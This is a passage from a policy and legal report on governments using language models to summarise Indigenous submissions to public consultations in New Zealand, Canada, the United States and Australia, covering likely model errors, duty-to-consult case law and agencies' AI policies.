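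A submission's position in a batch may also matter. Research cited in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) shows that language models tend to neglect the middle of a long input. If an official pastes 200 submissions into a model and asks for a single summary, an iwi's submission at number 100 may get less attention than an angling club's at number one. PlanAI largely avoids this problem by summarising each submission first, although details can still disappear when it combines the summaries.

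### Indigenous languages and Indigenous English

Few of these tests measure performance in languages other than English. The Ministry for Regulation had people translate the submissions it received in te reo Māori, so its consultation does not show how a model would have handled them. In their research review *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2026) found that models often perform worse in languages with little digital text. They also cite an estimate that 88% of languages have "exceptionally limited resources" online.

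Some Indigenous languages have much more text available for training models than others. Nunavut's legislature publishes its debates in Inuktitut and English, which gives developers a large body of matched sentences to train translation systems on. Te reo Māori has newspapers, broadcasts and official documents, while many Aboriginal languages in Australia have very little published text. The type of text matters too, so a model that learned Inuktitut mainly from parliamentary debates would probably do better with a formal letter from an Inuit organisation than with an elder's account of a hunting trip.

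Grammar and spelling create further difficulties. A single Inuktitut word can express a whole English sentence, and writers may use either syllabic characters or Roman letters. An official who searches for the word for "land" could miss most of its appearances within longer words. Te reo Māori has regional forms, and some southern Māori write "k" where others write "ng", so Ngāi Tahu and Kāi Tahu are the same iwi. Software that doesn't account for this could count them as two submitters. Smith and colleagues warn that governments building their own multilingual AI may favour one form of a language and marginalise others. A model trained mostly on standard te reo could read a submission in a regional dialect less accurately, even if its average score in te reo was high.

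Most Indigenous submitters in these countries write in English, but sometimes in a variety that differs from the standard one. Smith and colleagues describe a study in which native speakers of several varieties of English judged a chatbot's replies to messages in their own variety. The speakers rated replies to eight other varieties 10% worse for lack of comprehension, 16% worse for stereotyping and 22% worse for demeaning content than replies to standard American and British English.

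The eight varieties included Jamaican, Scottish and African American English, but no Indigenous English from Australia, Canada or New Zealand. The researchers also judged chatbot conversations, and a model that answers messages badly may still sort them correctly. Still, the results suggest where models might misread submissions. In Aboriginal English, "deadly" means excellent and "sorry business" means mourning, so a crude sentiment tool could mark praise as criticism and mourning as an apology. Current models probably know such well-known terms. Unfamiliar grammar is harder for them, and so is a story whose point the writer expects the reader to work out.

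### The errors to expect

A language model may report a claim of jurisdiction as an opinion. Suppose a First Nation writes, "We have never surrendered our authority to manage this forest." The model could summarize this as "the respondent feels that local people should have more say in forest management". Officials might then weigh the statement against other people's policy preferences, when a claim to existing authority needs a legal answer. This error is easy to make because consultation summaries are meant to sound neutral, and phrases such as "respondents felt" or "some were concerned" make every kind of statement look like a preference.

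Arguments about relationships are also hard to fit into a theme list. People of the Whanganui River in New Zealand have a saying that means "I am the river and the river is me". It expresses a duty to the river and a claim to speak for it. In 2017 Parliament recognised the river as a legal person. A model choosing between "water quality", "recreation" and "cultural heritage" would probably pick "cultural heritage", which suggests preserving the past more than exercising authority. It might also pick "No Reason Given", as Consult did for some responses that did not fit its list. A person using the same list would be more likely to notice that none of the themes fits.

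Names and words with several meanings cause simpler mistakes. Waikato is a river, a region and an iwi (tribe), so "Waikato opposes the proposal" could refer to a council or the iwi. The Māori word *whenua* means both land and placenta, and *hapū* means both subtribe and pregnant. Context usually settles the meaning, so a good current model should get most of these right. The risk is higher for minor place names that rarely appear online. A model may replace one with a more familiar name that looks similar, and an official who doesn't know the area would have no reason to question it.

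As models improve, some of these errors will decline faster than others. Models should soon stop confusing a river with an iwi, if they have not already. A more capable model may also summarize a claim of jurisdiction accurately. But if officials give it a fixed list of themes that omits jurisdiction, and no way to report a missing theme, it will misfile the claim even if it understands it.

### Are human coders any better?

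Defenders of these tools reply that people also make many mistakes. When the Incubator for AI gave pairs of reviewers the same responses on disability benefits, the two reviewers chose identical themes only 65% of the time. PlanAI's developers point out, in the University of Liverpool's *The government wants local authorities to embrace AI* (2025), that planners may give more weight to the submissions they read most recently. Fu's point about tired coders applies especially to long submissions, such as those from iwi. Lazar and Manuali address the related objection that human summarisers are biased too.

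Some disagreement between reviewers is reasonable because many responses fit more than one theme, and some does less harm than it seems to. If six people divide up the submissions and each independently misses a jurisdictional argument half the time, an argument that appears in 20 submissions has only about a one in a million chance of being missed every time (0.5^20). A model that consistently fails to recognise the argument could miss it in all 20. The reviewers' chance of missing it every time is higher if nobody on the team knows anything about Treaty law, because their mistakes are then less independent.

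Language models have improved quickly, so old results are a poor guide to how well current models perform. In early 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the country's corporate regulator, had Meta's Llama 2 model summarise five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consulting firms. Assessors scored the human summaries at 81% and the model's at 47%. Llama 2 was already behind the best models of its day, and the trial had no separate score for Indigenous submissions. The version of GPT-4 that Fu tested in 2023 is also long out of date. A ministry choosing a model today needs fresh results for that model on the kind of submissions it expects to receive.

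Fu's third argument concerns staff time. Fu told RNZ that developers send in many of the submissions on local plans, and that planners who spent less time processing them could reach out to groups that officials hear from less often, including Māori. Using AI on routine submissions could therefore leave a council better informed about iwi views, but only if it used the saved hours for outreach instead of cutting staff.

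If an iwi complains that a ministry misread its submission, the ministry can also change the model's instructions, process all the submissions again and see which labels change. A team of people would take weeks to do the same and would remember their first answers. Fu noted that a model can record its steps for later review, too.

A rerun only works as an audit if the ministry has kept the exact instructions, the original texts and the name and version of the model. In the Hamilton pilot, Fu's team chose settings that made the answers as repeatable as possible, but warned that company updates could still change the model's behaviour. When a supplier retires the version a ministry used, nobody can reproduce the original result, although a newer model could still check it. A ministry should also save each label and summary with the submission it came from, so that an iwi can compare them directly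 even if the model has changed or been retired.

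## Can a machine-made summary satisfy a government's duty to consult?

An accurate summary of an iwi's submission does not by itself show that a government has met its duty to consult. That duty is a legal or treaty obligation to consult Indigenous peoples before acting on matters that affect their rights. It covers whom officials approach, how early, and what they do with the answers. No court or tribunal appears to have ruled on the use of AI in a consultation. But judges have ruled on older shortcuts, such as a minister relying on what an adviser said about 400 written representations.

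### What New Zealand's Treaty principles require

The Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission of inquiry, reports on claims that the Crown has breached the Treaty. Most of its recommendations are not binding. Because the Māori and English texts differ, the Tribunal judges the Crown's conduct against Treaty principles that it and the courts have developed over about fifty years.

The principle of partnership requires the Crown and Māori to deal with each other in good faith, which includes the Crown consulting Māori on matters important to them. The principle of active protection requires the Crown to take positive steps to safeguard Māori interests. The principle of good government concerns how the Crown uses its power to govern. The Tribunal has linked it to transparent policy making, and found in 2024 that the Crown had breached it by rushing changes to the law on Māori rights in the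 coast and sea.

In a 2016 report on Māori land law, the Tribunal said that proper consultation requires the Crown to listen with an open mind "and be ready to change and even start ...". The wording came from the Crown's own lawyers and echoes an early 1990s case about landing charges at Wellington airport, so the standard also applies outside Treaty claims. Officials can use software to find out what iwi wrote, but ministers must still be willing to change the policy in response. Even a good summary fails this test if it arrives after Cabinet has made up its mind.

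In 2011 the Tribunal reported on Wai 262, a claim about Māori culture and identity. It did not accept that Māori have exclusive ownership of all traditional knowledge, but it found that the Crown must protect the relationship between that knowledge and its kaitiaki, or guardians. It recommended that nobody exploit such knowledge commercially before consulting the kaitiaki and, in some cases, getting their consent.

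The second report, in 2021, was part of the Wai 2522 inquiry into a Pacific trade agreement whose e-commerce rules limit a government's power to keep data inside the country. The Tribunal found that these rules posed significant risks to Māori and that the Crown had fallen short of its duty of active protection. An iwi could use the same reasoning against a ministry that let a supplier process submissions overseas, as the Ministry for Regulation did. The argument would be untested, because the Tribunal was examining trade rules, which are much harder to change than a contract.

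### The Tribunal's report on the Regulatory Standards Bill

On 29 January 2025, the same day that officials told David Seymour they were considering AI tools, the protest movement Toitū te Tiriti took the Regulatory Standards Bill to the Waitangi Tribunal. By May, 13,680 Māori had registered support for the claim. The Tribunal loses its power to inquire into a bill once a minister introduces it to Parliament. Cabinet planned to introduce this one on 19 May, so the Tribunal held a one-day hearing by video on 14 May and published its *Interim Regulatory Standards Bill Urgent Report* (2025) two days later.

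The claimants argued that the Crown was making a major constitutional change without the informed consent of Māori. The Crown had held no targeted consultation with them. The public documents did not include a draft bill, and officials had blacked out much of the analysis of its effects on the Treaty. Māori also had to respond to the consultation on the Treaty Principles Bill at the same time. The New Zealand Māori Council, which joined the claim, complained that Cabinet had gone ahead although most submitters opposed the bill.

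Officials advised Seymour in September 2024 to engage with Māori early and throughout, starting with Māori experts before the public consultation. He did not accept the advice and appears to have written "What is a Māori expert???" beside it. He also crossed the Māori Council off a list of groups to consult, preferring iwi that the government regulates as businesses.

The Crown accepted that it had not engaged separately with Māori, and said this was because the bill had no direct impact on Māori interests. It added that it had chosen a general public consultation in good faith, and that many Māori had contributed to it.

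The Tribunal found that the Crown had breached the principles of partnership and active protection by letting Cabinet decide the bill's contents without meaningful, targeted consultation with Māori. It said introducing or passing the bill without such consultation would be a further breach, and recommended that the Crown stop work on the bill and start good-faith talks. Seymour replied, in RNZ's *Waitangi Tribunal recommends 'immediate halt' Regulatory Standards Bill* (2025), that the consultation had been open for nearly two months and drawn 114 submissions on behalf of iwi and hapū, and that a select committee would follow. Cabinet went ahead with the bill three days later.

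On this finding, the Crown would still have been in breach even if a model had summarised all 114 submissions perfectly, because it had not talked to Māori directly. Seymour's figures show that iwi could write to the government, but that is a weaker form of contact than a conversation in which the government has to answer.

The Tribunal's report never mentions AI, although the ministry's summary of submissions was in evidence. The Tribunal relied on the summary's figures, which an AI model had helped produce, to show how strong the opposition was, so in this case the machine-made counts helped the Māori claimants.

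The Tribunal also misread the figures. It gives 19,718 as the number of submissions from individuals and 301 as the number from organisations, but these figures count only submissions labelled "oppose". It makes the same mistake in referring to "the 89 iwi or hapū that submitted", though the same paragraph gives the correct total of 114. The Tribunal's description of who had opposed the bill therefore left out the 25 iwi and hapū submissions labelled "unclear". The mistake did not change the outcome, but it shows that a doubtful label can distort later accounts of the submissions.

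Officials also made errors. On the day the report came out, the Ministry for Regulation sent Seymour a summary saying the Tribunal had found that releasing documents with redactions was not a breach of the Treaty. The Tribunal had made no such finding. It had noted that the Ombudsman was looking into the redactions, and said that the incomplete information made the Crown's breach more significant. The summary also mentioned "clear opposition" but left out that the Tribunal was describing opposition by Māori. The officials had only hours to write the briefing, and nothing in it suggests that software was involved. Any test of whether an AI summary is good enough for a minister should take into account that human summaries sometimes contain errors this serious.

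### What Canadian courts require

Canadian courts can enforce the duty to consult, so their rulings have more force than the Tribunal's reports. The main authority is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Haida Nation v. British Columbia (Minister of Forests)* (2004). The Haida claimed title to Haida Gwaii, a group of islands off British Columbia, and objected when the province renewed a licence to log there and approved its transfer to the forestry company Weyerhaeuser. The Court held that a government must consult once it knows of a credible claim and is considering action that might harm the claimed right, even if the claim is unproven. The duty comes from the honour of the Crown, the principle that the state must deal honourably with Indigenous peoples.

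How much the government must do depends on the strength of the claim and the seriousness of the possible harm. If the claim is weak or the effect minor, it may only have to give notice, share information and discuss any issues the Indigenous group raises. If the claim is strong and the damage could be serious and hard to compensate, it may have to hold "deep consultation", which can include a chance to make submissions, a formal part in the decision, and written reasons that show how the group's concerns affected the decision. It does not have to reach agreement, but it may have to change its plans. The Court illustrated this with New Zealand's guide to consulting Māori, which tells officials to seek opinions on unfinished proposals and give feedback during consultation and after the decision.

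The Supreme Court of Canada has said that governments may leave procedural parts of a consultation to the company that wants to develop the land, but keep the legal responsibility themselves. By analogy, a ministry could pay a firm to sort submissions using software, but it could not blame the firm if a First Nation's objection went missing. More recently, a British Columbia court overturned the approval of a forestry licence transfer. According to *Consultation Commitments and Commercial Consequences*, by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, the judge said that the Crown could not rely on private business negotiations to meet its duty, and that deep consultation requires dialogue, including meetings. A process consisting mainly of emails and letters is open to challenge.

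Canada's duty to consult does not extend to law-making, where many consultations take place. In 2012 the federal government introduced two bills that weakened environmental protection, without consulting the Mikisew Cree First Nation, whose treaty protects its right to hunt, trap and fish. According to the official summary of the Supreme Court of Canada's *Mikisew Cree First Nation v. Canada (Governor General in Council)* (2018), seven of the nine judges found no binding duty to consult before Parliament passes a law. Five judges said the honour of the Crown still applied to law-making.

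Law Times' *Imposing consultation obligations on elected legislature might constrain it* points out that the ruling does not cover regulations, which the executive makes. A First Nation could therefore challenge a badly summarised consultation on fishing regulations, but probably not one on a fisheries bill. It would also have to show that the decision could harm one of its rights, which would be difficult for a broad policy such as Canada's AI strategy.

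### Articles 18 and 19 of the UN Declaration

Newer Canadian cases use the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples to decide how demanding the duty to consult is. Article 18 gives Indigenous peoples the right to take part in decisions that would affect their rights, through representatives they choose by their own procedures. Article 19 requires states to consult them in good faith, through their own representative institutions, "in order to obtain their free, prior and informed consent" before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them. This means consent given without pressure, in advance and with full information.

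These articles require governments to consult a people through its own representative institutions, which gives officials another reason to identify collective submissions correctly. Article 19 also covers legislation, on which Indigenous peoples have no enforceable right to be consulted under the *Mikisew Cree* ruling.

In February 2025 Canada's Federal Court applied the Declaration to a planned nuclear waste site at Chalk River, Ontario, which the Kebaowek First Nation opposed. Seaman reports in *Recent Federal Court decisions find UNDRIP must inform the Crown’s duty* that the judge found the consultation inadequate. Article 29 of the Declaration requires free, prior and informed consent before anyone stores hazardous materials on Indigenous land. The judge required deep consultation and negotiations aimed at a "mutually accepted arrangement", through a process adapted to the First Nation's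 own laws, knowledge and practices. She did not treat Article 29 as a right to block the project, as Fasken's *The Federal Court Finds That FPIC Is Not a Veto* (2025) explains. The law firm Mandell Pinder stresses that she expected more than the usual consultation. The company behind the site appealed.

A case about British Columbia's mineral claims may be the closest a court has come to ruling on automation. The province ran an online registry that let people claim mineral rights on First Nations' land without consultation. The Gitxaala Nation challenged it, and in 2023 a judge held that granting these claims triggered the duty to consult. On appeal, the Gitxaala won a broader ruling based on the Declaration, which the Canada Climate Law Initiative describes as a move toward more substantive consultation, though without a veto. The registry worked as intended, but it was unlawful because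 its designers had not included a step for an official to talk to the people affected.

Written submissions can still be a large part of a lawful process. The Lummi Nation, in Washington State, claimed rights in Canada and said the government had failed to consult it about a port project in Vancouver. Canada's Federal Court (2025) considered whether the Crown owed the Lummi a duty to consult and found that it had fulfilled that duty. Mandell Pinder reports that the judge relied on the evidence and the written and oral submissions the Lummi had given to a review panel during a ten-year assessment. The Lummi had not received the funding offered to Indigenous nations resident in Canada. The panel process also gave them a hearing, which they would not get by sending a submission to a consultation inbox.

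### The United States and Australia

US federal agencies consult tribes as governments, separately from the public. A 2000 executive order directs them to consult tribal officials while developing regulations that affect tribes. The agency then publishes a summary of the tribes' concerns and states how far it has met them. It must also give the White House budget office any written communications from tribal officials.

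Tribes cannot sue to enforce the order, but they can sue under laws such as the National Historic Preservation Act, which requires agencies to consult them about historic sites. In 2010 the Quechan Tribe sued on these grounds, and a federal judge in California halted a solar power project. The government pointed to its many letters, reports and meetings, but the judge said the number of contacts did not prove that it had consulted the tribe. The judge also said that public meetings, or talks with contractors who had no authority to act for the agency, did not count as consultation between governments.

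The US Forest Service wrote to the Pueblo of Sandia and other tribes in New Mexico to ask for details of sacred sites in a canyon, and got few specifics back. In 1995 an appeals court held that the agency had not made a reasonable effort to identify such sites, partly because it had reason to know that the tribes might be unwilling to disclose the details. Likewise, if a model finds no mention of burial grounds in a set of submissions, officials cannot conclude that there are none.

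Australia has no national treaty with its First Peoples and no general duty to consult like Canada's, so protection depends on particular statutes and on state governments. In 2025 Victoria became the first state to pass a treaty law. The law set up an elected First Peoples' body, part of an institution called Gellung Warl, and requires the government to consult that body on laws and policies directed specifically at First Peoples. Having a permanent elected body makes it easier for officials to know whose submission to read first. The Liberal and National parties voted against the law and promised to repeal it.

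### Does reading by machine count as considering?

The most detailed judicial explanation of what it means to consider a submission comes from an Australian case about a bridge. In 1994 the minister for Aboriginal affairs, Robert Tickner, banned building a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia for 25 years, to protect places sacred to Ngarrindjeri women. The law required him to consider a report and the roughly 400 representations attached to it. The representations reached his office in Canberra the day before he made his decision, while he was in or near Sydney. An adviser read them and assured him that the report reflected them adequately.

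In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), the Federal Court of Australia ruled for developers who had challenged a minister's ban, and the ban fell. Chief Justice Black wrote that considering a submission involves "an active intellectual process directed at that representation". Staff could sort the submissions into categories, group identical ones and summarise some, but the minister had to read others himself, such as those that relied on photographs. He could not substitute an adviser's opinion that the report covered everything for reading them.

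Tickner did not open two sealed envelopes containing knowledge that only women were supposed to read. His adviser, a woman, read the contents for him, but the Court held that he had to consider them himself. A minister today could not meet this requirement by having a model summarise the restricted pages, because he would still be relying on a secondhand account, and the pages would also have gone to a software supplier. Black added that Aboriginal people need to know in advance who will read what they send, so that they can decide how much to disclose. The same reasoning supports telling people, before they write a submission, whether AI will process it.

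Later judges have been more willing to accept summaries. In the High Court of Australia's *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), an American facing deportation had sent 213 pages of letters and other documents asking to keep his visa. The minister read only his department's 13-page summary and its 15-page draft of his reasons for refusing. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Departmental Advice in Ministerial Decision-Making*, he decided about 30 hours after receiving the file. Five judges held that this was lawful. A minister may rely on a summary alone if it is accurate, covers all the essential content, and deals with material that is suitable for summarising.

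The High Court treated *Tickner* as specific to the statute in that case, so an iwi or First Nation cannot assume that a minister must read its submission personally. But Parliament can still require a minister to do so, and the department's mistakes count as the minister's. The Court also described an earlier ruling in which judges warned that a summary may be inappropriate if it weakens a substantial argument.

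A supporter of AI could use *McQueen* to make a good case that it makes no difference whether an official or a model wrote a summary. The judges asked whether the summary was accurate and complete, and the law in question did not prescribe how the minister should receive his information.

Judges have allowed ministers to rely on summaries because the law treats a department's knowledge as the minister's own. That reasoning is difficult to apply when a model produces the summary and no official opens the submission, because the department has no knowledge to pass on. In *Pintarich*, a 2018 tax case, a majority of Australia's Federal Court held that a computer-generated letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. One judge dissented, warning that the law would have to adapt as agencies automated more of their work. The case was about making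 a decision, not considering a submission, but a court could easily extend the majority's reasoning.

The other, practical difficulty is that a ministry relying on *McQueen* has to know that the summary is accurate and complete, so someone must compare it with the original. Checking a sample of summaries may be enough for short emails, but not for an iwi's thirty-page submission. The summary imagined earlier, "some Māori groups raised concerns about allocation", would fail the High Court's test even if a person had written it, because it omits the essential point that the iwi denies the Crown's authority to allocate the water.

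### Can officials respond from theme counts?

The duty to respond is harder to automate than the duty to consider. Under *Haida*, deep consultation may require written reasons that show how the Indigenous group's concerns affected the decision. Officials cannot use a count of how many people mentioned a topic to explain to a First Nation why the government rejected its argument, because the explanation has to address the argument itself.

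If 4,000 people object to a road because of noise, the government can answer them all in one paragraph with little lost. But if one hapū objects that the road crosses land the Crown took illegally from its ancestors, the reply "12 submitters raised cultural concerns, which the government has considered" does not answer the objection. The hapū cannot tell whether officials thought its history was wrong, thought it was right but outweighed by traffic needs, or never understood it.

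A model could also help officials respond to a long submission by listing each separate claim, so that they can check they have answered all of them, and by drafting the reply. The High Court accepts that a minister may adopt reasons that officials drafted, as long as they are the real reasons for the decision. If the same rule applied to a model's draft, the danger would be that a model can easily produce plausible reasons for a decision the minister made on other grounds. An iwi would find it hard to prove that this had happened unless the ministry had kept dated drafts and notes.

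The courts also expect more than a written reply. In the Kebaowek case, the judge called for talks aimed at agreement, which means the First Nation must be able to answer the government's reasons before the decision becomes final.

### Does it help if a person reads the text as well?

A careful human reader can solve most of the problem of making sure submissions are considered, by checking the model's summary, noticing what it missed and passing on the original pages. The Ministry for Regulation did fairly well by this standard, since its staff read all 114 iwi and hapū submissions regardless of the model's output. The Tribunal still found a breach, because reading a submission is only one part of consultation.

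The timing of the human reading also matters. The ministry gave Seymour the model's first totals when staff were less than halfway through the longer and collective submissions. If a minister forms a view from early counts, submissions read later have to change his mind, which makes the Tribunal's standard of an open mind harder to meet. A ministry could avoid this by holding back the totals until staff had finished reading the collective submissions.

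Some readers are better placed than others to check a model's summary. The Kebaowek ruling requires a process that takes account of the First Nation's own laws, and an official who doesn't know those laws may approve a summary that contains a serious mistake. The law firm OKT Law (2025) considers the ruling an important victory for Indigenous groups, but one that raises new questions about how governments should apply the Declaration in practice. One of those questions is whether a government should pay people from the First Nation to do the reading.

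If a statute requires a named person to consider submissions, as in *Tickner*, a thorough reading by someone else may not be enough. Officials need to check the law before they decide who will read each submission. They should also record who read each one and when, because a judge who doubts that anyone considered a submission will ask for evidence. In *McQueen*, the courts did not believe the minister's signed statement that he had considered the documents.

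## What rules do officials follow now when they use AI on submissions?

Officials who use AI on submissions follow privacy law, voluntary charters and their own ministries' policies. In New Zealand, Australia and Canada, the binding rules mostly protect individuals, while Indigenous data is addressed mainly in guidance and internal policies that nobody outside the agency enforces.

### What New Zealand's Privacy Act covers

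The Privacy Act 2020 limits how all New Zealand ministries collect, store, use and disclose personal information, which means information about an identifiable living person. An iwi is not a person in this sense, so the Act gives it no right to see or correct what a ministry holds about it. Most information about the dead also falls outside the Act, though the names of ancestors may be the most sensitive part of an iwi's submission.

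For example, before the Ministry of Transport put submissions on speed limits through Microsoft's Copilot, staff assessed the pilot against each of the principles and rated it compliant, mainly because they would remove names and contact details first (Ministry of Transport, 2024). They also relied on a notice on the front of the consultation document that the ministry might use an AI tool. The ministry offered no opt-out, reasoning that people were also reading every submission and that staff had removed the personal information. Every risk on the assessment's checklist, such as a new way of identifying someone or tracking their movements, concerns individuals.

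The Act generally bars agencies from using personal information for a new purpose, but makes an exception if they use it in a form that identifies nobody. A ministry could therefore remove the names from old submissions and search them for evidence against an iwi's land claim without breaching the Act. Sending the text to an overseas contractor may not count as disclosure, because the Act treats a contractor that only processes information for a ministry as part of that ministry.

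Since May 2026, the law has generally required an agency that gets someone's personal information from another source to tell that person. A ministry might have to notify a woman whose cousin names her in an account of their whakapapa, but it would not have to notify their hapū.

Privacy law leaves some room for Māori interests. The Privacy Commissioner must consider cultural perspectives, and Tukaki (2026), in *Privacy Commissioner Urges Māori Voice in the Future of Data*, reports the Commissioner's view that protecting privacy must go together with recognising Māori perspectives on data. A 2025 code on biometric data, such as face scans, requires agencies to weigh the cultural effects on Māori before they start, but there is no equivalent for written submissions.

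In 2021 the High Court considered the Ministry of Health's refusal to give a Māori health agency the details of unvaccinated Māori, whom the agency wanted to contact. The court held that officials had to use their discretion under the health privacy code consistently with the Treaty, and told the ministry to decide again. An iwi could argue that officials must also act consistently with the Treaty when they choose how to handle its submission. But the 2021 case was about sharing data with Māori, and the argument that a ministry must keep data from a software supplier would be new.

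### The Algorithm Charter and the AI framework

New Zealand agencies began signing the Algorithm Charter in 2020. Signatories promise to bring a te ao Māori (Māori worldview) perspective into how they develop and use algorithms. The charter applies to algorithms that can significantly affect people's wellbeing or are likely to harm many people unintentionally, and in practice each agency judges whether its own system qualifies.

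In July 2024, the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties asked the Ministry of Transport how it had built a te ao Māori perspective into the speed limits pilot, and whether it had checked the tool against Te Tiriti. The ministry answered that it did not expect a limited pilot to have the kind of impact the charter covers. It had not sought ethics advice, also because the pilot was limited.

That is a fair reading of the charter for a trial in which staff also read every submission. It would be harder to defend if a model labelled an iwi's submission and no one read it. Even then, officials could argue that misreading one submission doesn't harm many people. A threshold based on the number of people harmed suits a treaty partner badly, because a decision about a river may affect only one iwi.

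Nobody outside the agencies enforces the Algorithm Charter. A review of the charter's first year suggested an oversight body, but there is no public sign that officials have considered one, according to *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*. The Government Chief Digital Officer has appointed an expert panel on AI, but it has no oversight powers. The same office has promised a central register of AI systems by 2027.

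The New Zealand Government's *Public Service AI Framework*, released in early 2025, covers all AI in the public service but isn't binding. Under it, agencies should publicly disclose when they use AI and how it affects outcomes, "as relevant and appropriate". It lists the Treaty among the laws and conventions that agencies have to work within. Global Government Forum's *New Zealand government forges path to responsible AI with new framework* adds that Treaty commitments and Māori views are meant to inform work on ethics, bias and data. The framework's five principles come from the OECD, and the AI Forum's Māori panel doubted that the OECD's approach would adequately cover tikanga.

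The New Zealand Government now offers agencies a more detailed template AI policy. An agency that adopts it commits to identifying when an AI system may materially affect Māori data or communities. Officials also plan an assurance model for checking AI services in operation, as part of the *Public Service AI work programme*, whose aims include embedding Māori views. Keats and Maharaj (2025), in *Government releases guidance for the responsible use and adoption of Generative AI*, interpret the framework and its accompanying guidance as a clear commitment to increased use of AI.

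### What ministries tell their own staff

The Ministry for Regulation's AI policy took effect on 29 April 2025, three months after the ministry agreed to let PublicVoice use AI on the Regulatory Standards Bill submissions. Staff may use Copilot to analyse and summarise submissions, but may not upload them to ChatGPT, Gemini or similar tools. According to text released in November 2025, this is because Copilot works inside the ministry's own Microsoft account, so control of the data "remains with the Ministry" (Ministry for Regulation, 2025). This addresses concerns about leaks, but it does not give Māori control of the data, which is what Māori data sovereignty is about.

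A separate rule in the same policy requires staff who enter or produce information about Māori people, language, culture, resources or environments to follow the government's Māori data governance model and either consult established Treaty partners or take their advice. This would cover almost any submission from an iwi, so officials should talk to Treaty partners before asking Copilot to summarise one. But the passage that allows staff to use Copilot on submissions doesn't repeat this condition, so officials could easily miss it.

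The policy is also inconsistent in places. Another rule requires staff to limit their exchanges with AI systems to information that is already publicly discoverable, but many submissions to a ministry are not when officials first analyse them. The fifteen numbered rules cover what staff must do but not what a contractor may do, although the arrangement that mattered for the bill involved a contractor. The ministry has since used AI on public feedback in the engagement summary for its telecommunications review, and a reply by the Ministry for Regulation (2026) refers to an explanation of this in the summary.

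The Ministry for the Environment consults on rivers, land and climate, so its rules probably matter more to iwi. Under its *AI Use Policy*, staff should engage with Treaty partners when Māori data or interests are involved, and should understand what using AI means for whakapapa, tapu and traditional knowledge. The policy also binds contractors, and staff who breach it may face disciplinary action. The ministry measures the policy's success by how many people use unapproved tools, whether staff know how to request new ones, and how many contractors declare that they use AI. None of these measures tracks engagement with iwi.

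The Ministry of Social Development's *Transparency Notice* for submitters says that staff may use MAXQDA, the text analysis program that PublicVoice also listed, when a consultation or select committee process draws a large response. Staff give it selected passages on one topic at a time, and it suggests groupings and themes. They don't use the AI features to rank or weight submissions or to profile submitters. The ministry has completed a formal privacy and risk assessment. The AI features run on servers in Europe, which generally delete the text within 48 hours, and MAXQDA's stated policy is not to train its model on the text.

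This notice is good compared with the others. Submitters learn which program the ministry uses, where their text goes, how long it stays there and what can go wrong, including that AI may miss nuance and oversimplify complex views. But the notice doesn't mention Māori data, te reo Māori or Te Tiriti. The checks are also better at catching false themes than missing ones. Analysts compare each suggested theme with the original submissions, which should expose a theme that nobody raised. If the software never suggests a theme about who has authority over a river, analysts have to notice the gap themselves. Sorting passages by topic could also separate an iwi's argument about jurisdiction from the example that explains it.

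The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment has no finished policy because it stopped drafting one in March 2026. Pennington adds that the ministry received a recommendation that month to expand AI "across all common processes", and that it did not tell the staff it had consulted that it had stopped work on the policy.

### The 2026 guidance for regulators

In May 2026 the Ministry for Regulation issued *Responsible AI in Action*, guidance for the leaders of all regulatory agencies. It advises them to treat Māori data as taonga and to engage with Māori who are affected by a regulatory activity or have authority in relation to it. Leaders should be able to answer "yes" to every question on its checklist, including whether they have considered and addressed the impacts on Māori, data sovereignty or cultural values. Its advice on suppliers includes finding out where they hold data and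 writing audit rights into the contract.

The guidance lists finding themes in submissions as a good first project because staff can easily check the results and errors are unlikely to cause harm. It adds that leaders should consider whether the public expects a person to do the job. The advice is reasonable for a pile of similar emails but doubtful for collective submissions. Reviewers in the Scottish test of Consult spotted reasons that the tool had missed, but they were reading the responses themselves, not just checking a list of themes as an official might.

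When asked who had provided the advice on Māori and Te Tiriti, the Ministry for Regulation (2026) replied on 2 July that "no specific Māori expertise was involved" in developing or peer reviewing the guidance. It described the guidance as high-level and advisory, and said it points readers to trusted sources instead of exploring Māori data sovereignty in detail. The ministry did not want to duplicate existing guidance or step into areas led by other agencies, such as Te Puni Kōkiri, the ministry for Māori development. It said it had taken a similar approach to procurement and privacy, and that the guidance would continue to evolve.

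The explanation fits the passages on Māori data, which are short and mostly refer readers elsewhere. A regulator that follows the link to Te Mana Raraunga will find expertise, although the network's volunteers already struggle to consult their own members. The explanation doesn't cover the advice that submissions are a low-risk place to start, because that advice is the ministry's own judgement. It is also the advice most likely to affect iwi. The ministry did hear from others while preparing the guidance. It invited 32 agency leaders to a roundtable in November 2025 and co-hosted an event in March 2026 where AI vendors demonstrated their tools. The published document thanks consultancies and software firms.

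### Select committees

Select committees still had no common rules on AI in July 2025. David Wilson, the Clerk of the House, told RNZ that month that he wanted principles and "some business rules" in place before his office used it. The ministry that analyses the submissions on a bill may apply its own rules. The Ministry of Social Development's notice, for example, covers its work for committees, but requests to see or correct personal information go to the Clerk's office.

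Parliament's review of its Standing Orders, the rules that govern its business, offered a way to settle the matter. The New Zealand Law Society (2025) listed the use of AI to analyse submissions among deficiencies that could weaken the rule of law. By contrast, the law firm Franks Ogilvie, in its *Review of Standing Orders 2026* (2025), asked Parliament to explore AI-assisted analysis. A common rule on notifying submitters or on Māori submissions would be compatible with either position, since even a committee that welcomes AI has to decide what to tell submitters.

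### The Human Rights Commission's recommendations

In August 2026, New Zealand's independent Human Rights Commission published *AI and Digital Technologies*, which argues that the country needs no new framework because human rights law and Te Tiriti already supply one. It makes two main recommendations to the government. The first is a national digital infrastructure strategy that upholds Māori data sovereignty, with one body accountable for it. The second is that the government develop, in partnership with Māori, a national method for assessing the risks of AI in both public agencies and private companies.

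Some of the smaller proposals would change more for an iwi that has sent in a submission. The commission wants impact assessments based on Te Tiriti when agencies buy AI systems, a national register of the algorithms they use, and a complaints process open to groups as well as individuals. Group complaints would fill the gap in the Privacy Act, which doesn't let an iwi complain in its own right that a ministry has misused its information. In a foreword, Dayle Takitimu, the commission's Indigenous Rights Governance Partner, writes that the right to free, prior and informed consent is "directly engaged" where AI systems and data practices affect Māori rights and interests. She relies partly on the 2021 vaccination data case. Her claim is stronger than any in the ministries' policies, but neither her foreword nor the recommendations bind the government.

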